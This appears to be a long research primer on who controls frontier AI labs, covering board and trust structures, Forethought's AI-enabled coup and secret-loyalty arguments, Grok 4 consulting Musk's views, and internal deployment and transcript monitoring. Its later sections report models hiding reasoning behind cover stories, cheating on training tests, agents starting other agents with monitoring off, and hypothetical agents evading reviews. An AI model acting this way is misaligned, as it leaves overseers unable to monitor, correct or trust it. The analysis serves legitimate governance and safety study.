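Changing the trust is difficult but possible. Under the certificate that loops examined, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of shareholders. Any other way to dissolve the trust would be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz studied the later filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

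The listing also gave Anthropic's seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. The founders keep this majority however little stock they own, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the arrangement has fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by investors to replace it.

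All this protects Anthropic very well from its shareholders, but less well from its founders. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee.

It is also unclear who would act if the trustees became too lenient. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

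### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's directors can overrule DeepMind's leaders, whether that serves the public interest or harms it, and no separate body exists to hold them to a public mission. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes. Alphabet also has a large advertising business, so its board could probably withstand the kind of walkout by AI researchers that would have ruined OpenAI in 2023.

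Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. A founder with that much power can ignore both investors who want faster releases and directors who want slower ones. The directors may give good advice, but the founder can remove them, so whether the lab keeps to its mission depends on one person's judgment.

Some investors seem willing to accept a lack of votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though the share structure may not be the reason, since strong founders may pick better companies.

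The table applies the three questions to each body.

| Body | Does it get the facts? | Can it stop a decision? | Can it survive investors and staff leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's board, November 2023** | Not reliably, by its own account | Yes, it dismissed the chief executive | No, Altman returned in four days |
| **OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee** | Unknown | Yes, the committee can halt a release | Untested |
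| **Anthropic's trust** | Advance notice of a few major actions, otherwise unknown | Through the directors it appoints; any direct veto is undisclosed | Well protected from shareholders, untested against staff and suppliers |
| **Alphabet's board** | Probably, through normal reporting | Yes, but it has no special public mission to enforce | Probably, because Alphabet has other businesses |
| **Meta's and xAI's boards** | Depends on the founder | Not against the founder | The founder probably can, the directors only with the founder's support |

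OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic's structure has the best protection from shareholders. Outsiders can say least about the first question, and the other two depend on it.

### Do such structures wear down over time?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments. In an invented example, each shareholder of a clean company would give up $20 to keep it clean, and a bidder who plans to run it dirtily offers each of them a $5 premium. A shareholder who could decide the outcome alone would refuse. But a shareholder with only a 1% chance of deciding it may feel responsible for only 1% of the result, and so weigh 20 cents against the $5. If they all reason this way, they all sell, although each would have preferred to keep the company clean. Directors who expect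 this may adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep bidders away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their missions by taking power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this may not be enough, because shareholders aren't the only ones who push for profit. Startups cannot afford to pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay partly in equity. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Special voting shares don't protect against them. The chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI's crisis is speculation, but the account fits the order of events well.

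Anthropic has more financial room than OpenAI had in 2023. By Mowshowitz's count it has $131 billion on hand, so it could do without new investors for a while. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can't pay for without enormous growth. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock without votes, but they can still influence the company because they supply it with computing power.

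One possible remedy is to pay employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But whoever measured safety would then control everyone's pay. Such shares also typically pay out after three years, too soon to reflect a danger that takes ten years to appear.

The case for these structures is that they can be worth having even if they don't always hold a lab to its mission. In the earlier example of a release that would earn a lab $20 billion, a purely selfish lab would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 4%, while society would accept only 0.2%. If the board made the lab give everyone else's gains and losses a tenth of the weight of its own, the lab's limit would fall to about 0.5%. Even this small weight lowers the limit sharply because the harm to outsiders is so large, provided the board knows the risk and applies the weight.

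Some evidence suggests that a company's structure affects its decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the right to choose the commercial company's directors, and it might well have lost that right if two attorneys general had not had authority over it as a charity. Research on companies owned by foundations, most of them European, finds that they are fairly successful commercially. It also suggests that keeping some distance between foundation directors and company managers helps to stop profit motives from taking over, which counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, which they would have no reason to do if they were sure that this status changed nothing.

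Anthropic decided in late November to delay training its next model, within days of its listing, when pressure from new shareholders should have been a concern. This is some evidence against rapid drift from its mission. But it does not show that the trust or the board caused the delay, because the founders may have wanted it anyway.

By contrast, two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed" guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they find only one precedent, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice cream company is a weak basis for predictions about AI, but the example does suggest that a board strong enough to keep a lab to its mission could also be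 strong enough to make serious mistakes that nobody can correct.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about who holds power at a lab without anyone's help:

- **The certificate of incorporation.** This sets out who elects which directors, who breaks ties and whose consent an amendment needs. Comparing versions is often more useful than reading one. Earlier versions of Anthropic's, for instance, required special approval for matters listed in a secret agreement, and the version that loops examined did not.
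- **Stock market filings.** A listed company has to disclose its directors, its committees and any special voting rights. These show whether the safety committee includes executives, and how long a seat that belongs to the mission's guardians stays empty.
- **Agreements with governments.** OpenAI's memorandum with California is public, so anyone can compare its terms with the foundation's current board.
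- **The public benefit statement.** At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its goals for the public benefit and its success in meeting them. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to, but at a listed company an outsider can become a shareholder by buying a single share.

The directors choose the standards for that last report, so a company can set itself easy goals. None of these documents shows what executives told the board before a release, or whether a director objected. Before the listing, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed. loops pointed out that, without seeing the voting agreement, outsiders can't rule out that it requires the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

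## Could a few people inside a lab use its AI to gain power?

OpenAI's employees could defeat their board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI agents did most of the work, employees would lose that leverage and find it harder to stop a chief executive from doing serious harm. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to whole countries in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power, and that leaders of AI companies are among the people best placed to try.

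### Why seizing power has needed many people

In a coup, a small group takes control of a state illegally, by force or by removing the checks on its power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied.

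A fraction of the army can carry out a coup if everyone else believes it has already succeeded. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most will join whichever side seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce victory before they have won. This rarely works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

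Forethought's argument is that AI could remove this protection:

1. AI surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and other skills useful for taking power, and can control robots that replace soldiers.
2. Companies, governments and armies replace people with AI, partly because their rivals are doing so.
3. The people who might have refused an illegal order no longer have a role in carrying it out.
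4. Whoever commands the AI's loyalty, or has far better AI than everyone else, can take power with little human help.

The last step is the most disputable, because AI does not have to obey one person. A society could require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought describes three risk factors that could defeat this safeguard.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

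AI might be openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Forethought imagines a lab that replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers reply that this would hurt productivity. Nobody is planning a coup at this point, but the executives now have a workforce that will do things the old one might have refused to do.

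An AI might instead be secretly loyal to a few people inside the lab. This matters more once models help build their successors, because a model could pass its secret loyalty on to them. Even a model that only the lab's staff use could then affect systems that an army buys years later.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if governments and armies use little AI. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the first to automate its research might pull far ahead of the others. Inside the company, executives might also keep access to the strongest models while other staff lose it, either for security reasons or because agents have taken over their jobs. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to share Mythos Preview with other organizations was safer than keeping it entirely in-house.

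The three risks reinforce one another. An AI workforce that openly obeys a few insiders could build a secret loyalty to them into the next model without anyone else knowing, and outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to find it.

### What a plot inside a company would involve

Companies have rarely staged coups. Davidson's main precedent is the American fruit company that arranged one in a "banana republic". Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country, and suggested this is because it would need soldiers to operate them and several suppliers would have to collude. If one lab's AI designed most of a country's autonomous weapons, the lab would need neither soldiers nor the help of other suppliers.

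For now, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would need help. The most useful accomplices would be the people who run the final stages of training, which shape a model's character, and those who test it for hidden goals. Colleagues who review code, control access to the model or allocate computing power would have to join in or fail to notice. Any of these people could talk to a reporter or take a job at a rival. Davidson acknowledges not knowing exactly how labs are organized, so the people needed may differ from those listed here.

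The plotters would face further problems outside the company. A general-purpose model would probably not control an army's drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems that the plotters could take over, while military contractors reviewed the designs. Someone might also keep a copy of the model and use a better test years later to expose its loyalty to the plotters.

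Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised another difficulty: an AI that can deceive everyone else on the plotters' behalf might also be deceiving the plotters. Davidson replied that a lab already willing to release the model would have little extra reason to worry. But he conceded that plotters would probably need to spread their model faster than a cautious lab would, so a real fear of misalignment should discourage them.

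The human obstacles are the ones that the handoff to AI agents would remove. Outsiders are unlikely to see a plot directly, but they might learn that someone is clearing the way for one:

- Executives can use unrestricted models without logs or a second person's approval.
- A large share of the lab's computing power goes to a project that few employees know about.
- Agents replace the people who reviewed code or tested models.
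- The lab deletes old models and training records, or stops showing them to auditors.
- A ban on helping with power grabs disappears from the published rules for its models.

Most of these have innocent explanations, such as cost or security. An exemption that applies only to the most senior people is harder to explain, because they are the people the checks most need to constrain. Outsiders can see changes to published rules, but they would usually learn about the rest from an employee or an auditor.

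### Gaining influence without a coup

A lab's leaders can also gain power legally, by dominating markets, lobbying governments, or adjusting a model that millions of people consult so that its answers favor their views. Davidson thinks chief executives are quite likely to use AI to increase their influence somewhat, and much less likely to do something as extreme as giving an AI a secret loyalty.

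xAI provides an example of the milder kind. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper found that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved its chatbot Grok to the right on more than half of the questions tested. Most of the changes came from simple instructions such as "be politically incorrect". Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so this kind of control had limits.

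Courts, voters and competitors can push back against gradual gains in power in ways they cannot after a successful coup. But gradual gains can lead to a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. Until that order, outsiders would have seen an extremely successful company with an ordinary antitrust problem.

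### The model that looked up Elon Musk's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, calls on researchers to treat secret loyalties as a distinct problem. It reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, names the model as xAI's Grok 4 and the person as Elon Musk.

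Grok 4 displayed its reasoning and searches, so within days of its release in July 2025 users noticed that it was consulting Elon Musk's views before answering some questions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, 54 of the 64 sources it cited concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, got a similar result on the first attempt and saw the model search for Musk's posts before it answered "Israel". eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that the news agency AFP found the same behavior when it asked about colonizing Mars.

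The behavior was inconsistent. For another user, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched widely and compared the arguments.

The instructions that Willison could see did not direct Grok to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok identified xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked to Musk when asked for an opinion. xAI gave almost the same explanation on July 15. It added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, xAI had said that it did not want Grok to look up its developers' views and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

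xAI's account is plausible. Willison had proposed it first, and someone installing a secret loyalty would hardly let the model show its searches to every customer. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if somebody caused it on purpose, so on xAI's account Grok 4 did not have one. The case is better evidence that a model can defer to its owner without anyone asking it to.

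### What auditors would need to see

Tests that consist only of talking to a model can miss a secret loyalty. Auditors therefore ask for evidence about how the lab made the model. Forethought recommends giving them access to:

- the model's internal workings, so that they can study how it reaches an answer;
- its training data, and the code that produced the data;
- the training code and the history of changes to it, which can show who made each change;
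- logs of how people inside the lab have used its AI.

If a lab refuses, Forethought proposes instead that an internal team examine everything while outsiders see less. This is much weaker, because the internal team works for the people it might have to accuse. In practice, different labs give outside evaluators different terms.

Davidson also suggests that labs with similar abilities use their models to audit each other's, since two separately trained models are unlikely to share a loyalty to the same person. Davidson's second suggestion is that labs deposit a copy of each model with a trusted outsider. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's contents, would confirm that the copy matched the model in use. Plotters would then have to worry that someone could later expose them by running new tests on the copy.

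### Published rules, refusals and shared control

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it intends its models to behave and promises to be open about the ways they fall short. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the constitution directs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Anyone with access to Claude can make such a request and compare the response with the rule. A similar comparison was useful with Grok. Its instructions called for sources representing all sides of a controversy, so users could tell that it wasn't following them when it searched for one man's posts.

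The comparison works only if the published rules are the ones in force. In running notes on xAI, Willison (2026) points out that the company blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction missing from the prompts it had published. Anthropic says some of its specialized models do not fully fit its constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* concludes that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplied to the US defense department, where a rule against illegitimate power would matter most.

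A lab can also rewrite its rules. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not say who may amend the constitution or who must approve a change. An essay in Lawfare argues that talk of Claude's good character distracts from the company that builds and configures it.

Forethought wants models to refuse to insert secret loyalties or to help anyone get around a lab's security. Such a rule is hard to write without blocking legitimate work, because a researcher studying how to detect hidden loyalties may need to make very similar requests. Forethought suggests allowing ambiguous requests but logging them and having someone check them against the requester's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people.

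Shared control over training means that different teams handle different stages, more than one person reviews every change to the code, and the restrictions apply to the chief executive too. Labs do not always share control this way, even over simple changes. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made a controversial change to Grok's instructions without asking anyone for confirmation. That employee apparently meant well, but someone with bad intentions could have made a harmful change the same way.

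A determined chief executive could dismantle many of these checks. Forethought accepts this, but expects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that some checks, such as the terms of a government contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. Removing a check would also alert the staff who relied on it, if the lab still had such staff.

### How seriously to take it

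Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, but called the figure "very made up". The estimate covers coups by heads of state as well as by companies.

The scenario needs AI far more capable than anything available, as Forethought acknowledged in April 2025, and nobody has an army of autonomous robots that could replace human soldiers. But parts of the danger could arrive earlier. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that secret loyalties could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, a level OpenAI hopes to reach by March 2028. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel and help select targets. The limits of current AI are a strong reason to doubt that a coup will happen next year. But audits may take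 years to develop, and those limits are a weak reason to delay starting on them.

States may also be more likely culprits than companies. A head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and claim legal authority for it, whereas a company's leaders would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them and risk discovery. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes states as having very high technical skill and almost unlimited budgets. It notes that states risk diplomatic consequences or sanctions if caught, while an insider risks prosecution. It also describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, which fits a disgruntled engineer better than a chief executive.

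*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) ranks company leaders alongside states as the greatest concern, because company leaders have access to the training systems, can bypass monitoring, and will be among the last people AI replaces. A head of state seems to have an easier route to seizing power, especially in a country that is already autocratic, which makes a coup led by a lab less likely than the attention to labs might suggest. The case for checks inside labs is hardly weaker, because a foreign agent would need to tamper with the same training systems, and a president who wanted an obedient model would need a lab to supply it.

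The hardest objection to law-abiding AI as a remedy is that an AI army that enforced the law perfectly could keep an unjust government in power. Filan pointed out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally, which such an army might have prevented. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-abiding AI might lock in too much. One of his suggestions is for AI to predict how judges would rule if they acted in good faith. This would help when the law is ambiguous or a court is corrupt, but not when the law is clear and bad.

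AI could instead refuse both to help anyone seize power and to help the government crush resistance. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave domestic conflicts to human soldiers, who can refuse orders. But inaction can also decide who wins. Davidson thinks a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of a robot army could succeed if the other 90% stayed out of any constitutional crisis.

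## What happens inside a lab that outsiders cannot see?

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed it searching for Elon Musk's opinions. If xAI had kept the model for its own staff, nobody outside the company could have asked it a question or read its searches.

### What a release reveals

A public release lets customers, researchers and rivals test a model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make improvements once a problem becomes visible, whereas internal deployment "generates no such signals". Releases have also let outsiders follow the pace of progress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that progress over the past decade was public and fairly predictable, which gave governments some chance to prepare.

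METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* observed in January 2025 that many labs' safety policies concentrated on testing models before release. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the lab, whereas cars and toys mainly endanger the people who buy them. A thief can steal the model, an employee can misuse it in secret, or the model itself, working as an agent for the lab, can sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. A test just before release may come too late to prevent any of this.

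Labs have since begun to check models earlier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before using it widely inside the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. It also gave outsiders details of an unreleased model that the company calls "Model 2", as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But Anthropic runs these checks itself and decides how much to publish about them.

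### Apollo's two scenarios

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests frontier models and the systems that monitor them, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that labs would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do AI research replaces a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers, so it may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Withholding it also keeps it from competitors. There was some precedent, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

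In Apollo's first scenario, people lose control of an AI that is doing the lab's research. The lab gives the system the broad task of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down, and it gets better results whenever it quietly works around them. Each success reinforces its tendency to evade oversight. By the time anyone notices, copies of the system may be running throughout the company.

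Faster progress would give outsiders less time to notice what a lab is doing. The primer cites an estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, and supposes that AI researchers raise this to nine times. The lab would then make a normal year's efficiency gains in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

In the second scenario, a few people use the lab's hidden progress to gain power, which could happen even without a misaligned AI. According to the primer, new data centers and large chip orders have been useful signs that a lab is about to make progress. But if the gains came from better software, a lab could pull far ahead with the computers it already had, and there might be no "externally visible warning shots".

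Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Apollo acknowledged in 2025 that it had little evidence about how labs used their models internally. Employees and labs have since disclosed much more.

### The gap between public and internal models

In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

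Mills gives two technical reasons for the difficulty. First, labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, which can also reward cheating, and more capable models are better at cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

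In the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute the gap. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that its responsibility "starts in training" and extends to its own use of models, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

The claim about capability is well supported, because the labs have publicized some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. The claim about control is harder to check. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. But the reports of hidden reasoning come from anonymous sources, and the most worried employees have the strongest reason to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources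 also can't show how common the worry is among thousands of staff.

Some insiders want to keep the strongest models inside the labs and give outsiders access only through particular products, in fields such as science and mathematics. That would reduce misuse by customers, but not theft, misuse by insiders or misbehavior by agents inside the lab. Outsiders would also lose the chance to test the strongest models.

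### Handing over work, review and decisions

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Apollo's follow-up to the primer, describes how labs are handing their research over to agents. It divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of the work.

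Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. To give the public a better view, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that AI "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that an agent completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

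OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from 3.1 in September. Popular AI (2026) pointed out then, in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialized area.

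Such figures are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that the effect would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. So the same survey could mean that Anthropic was far from doubling its pace or quite close to it.

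Labs have a strong incentive to keep automating research. If the human part of a project takes a tenth of the total time, the project could go only ten times faster even if agents did the rest instantly. Cutting the human part to a twentieth would raise that limit to twenty times. The more a lab has automated, the more it gains by removing the people who remain, especially if a rival is doing the same. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

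People still make most of the important decisions. The September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was choosing the direction.

A manager's formal approval may also involve less control than it appears to. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant worked with an agent secretly instructed to favor one option, and participants chose the favored option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices. Still, a manager who approves nearly everything an agent recommends exercises little control.

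If a misaligned AI agent decided what research a lab did, it could favor model designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time. Either choice could look like ordinary bad judgment. The agent might also influence how the lab trains and tests the next model, which could then do the same for its successor. The lab would be pursuing goals that none of its staff had chosen, and its tests might not reveal this. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

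Pistillo and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that labs expect complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that fully designs its own successors is "not inevitable". But supervision can become minimal without disappearing, and the figures on review suggest that it already has.

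### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic uses AI monitors to check transcripts, which are records of what its agents did. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, or one to two in every thousand. Anthropic does not publish the total, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

On the internal platform that Anthropic uses most, the only one this estimate covers, people read about 50 transcripts. That is one in every 1–2 million transcripts, or 0.0001% at most, and one in every 2,000 that the monitors flag. OpenAI's figures for coding agents imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of their transcripts were sent to a person for review.

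We can learn little about safety from those percentages alone. Suppose one transcript in a million contains something dangerous. Staff who read 50 random transcripts a week would find a dangerous one about every 400 years. If they read a thousand times as many, they would find only two or three a year. People couldn't realistically read everything, either. OpenAI's agents produced so much text while solving the Navier–Stokes problem that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it.

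So machines have to choose what people read, and they can search at this scale. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's search found four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. The figure of 50 also counts only dedicated safety reviews. An engineer who corrects an agent during a project is overseeing it too, although labs have acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

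The estimate does show how much depends on the monitors. If they miss a dangerous transcript, or an AI summary makes it look harmless, a safety reviewer will almost certainly never read it. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and some of OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring turned off. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real transcripts. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledges it did not extensively evaluate its human review or the AI summaries that come before it.

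Apollo would probably get more work if governments adopted the standard it proposes, so it has a stake in the conclusion. But the figures come from the labs, which have no obvious reason to make their own oversight look less thorough than it is.

### What labs could disclose

Labs mostly report how much their agents do. Pistillo and colleagues argue that outsiders also need to know how much the agents decide and how well people can still catch and stop mistakes.

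A lab could test the first of these directly by planting flaws in its agents' work, such as code with a secret back door, and counting how many got past both the monitors and the people. The Transportation Security Administration already tests American airport screeners this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. Clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results the testers already know.

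Testing the whole process matters because small failures at each step add up. If monitors flagged 90% of the planted flaws and people dealt correctly with 80% of those, 28% would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. Testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a capable model may find others.

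A lab could test its decision-makers in the same way, by giving them deliberately bad proposals and counting how many they reject. The results would mean little unless the lab first said which decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model internally or weakening the monitoring. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

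The time from a flag to a remedy would show whether people can act before an agent does more damage. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so faster detection would have helped very little. A surge of flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. If they reviewed 50 a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, although a lab would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

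Two further disclosures would show how much freedom the agents have. One is the level of automation for each type of task, because an average can hide where automation is concentrated. Suppose a lab has ten research projects of ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every project, or it might lead every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere. In the second case, people already do little more than supervise two of the projects. The other disclosure is how much computing power agents can use without asking anyone, which limits the number and size of the experiments they can run.

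Charnock and colleagues had drawn up a broader list in April, covering what internal models can do, how labs use them, what safeguards apply and who governs them. They recommend starting with four questions:

1. What worrying behavior does the lab monitor, and how will it respond?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
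4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question addresses the gap that Mills described, which Apollo's measures largely leave out. The fourth question is weaker than a test with planted errors, because an expert could review every change and still miss most of the flaws. The lists work best together, but neither gives priority to the danger of a few insiders gaining power. Charnock and colleagues do propose that labs disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models, and how senior those employees are. This disclosure would help show whether access was narrowing to a few executives, and it probably belongs among the first questions.

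### What disclosure would cost

Some of this information is sensitive. A detailed description of a monitor could help attackers, or a misaligned model that read it, to evade the monitor. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors. If a lab announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might hurry to do the same.

These are good reasons to keep a monitor's design secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the share of planted errors it missed or a list of decisions reserved for people. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short public summary and a fuller confidential report to regulators or trusted evaluators. Labs would update both after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have already voluntarily published figures on their agents, which suggests that such summaries do not burden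 them much.

If a lab has to publish whatever it finds, it may choose not to look very hard, for fear of embarrassment. It may also point to a rival's worse results as a reason not to improve. Confidential reports would weaken the incentive not to look, but the public would then have to trust whoever read them.

The reports could also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify them, but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, since a lab would have a lot to gain from reporting better figures if the real ones might lead a government to halt its research. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators check its figures, which would help if they can see the underlying data.

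### Could a lab hide a large jump?

A lab would probably struggle to keep a large jump in capability completely secret for long. Many employees would know about it, and some of them talk, as Mills's sources did. Labs also want credit for what their models achieve, and they need to impress investors. Anthropic disclosed in a November stock market filing that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

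Even six months of secrecy could matter, because in the primer's example a lab makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in that time. OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for six months, when progress was slower and research depended far more on people. As agents take over the work, fewer employees will need to know what a lab is keeping secret. Satellite images would not help outsiders much, because a data center looks the same whether its chips serve customers or run internal agents.

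People may also disagree about whether a jump has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, and outsiders with only the public version of the report would have been even less able to settle the question.

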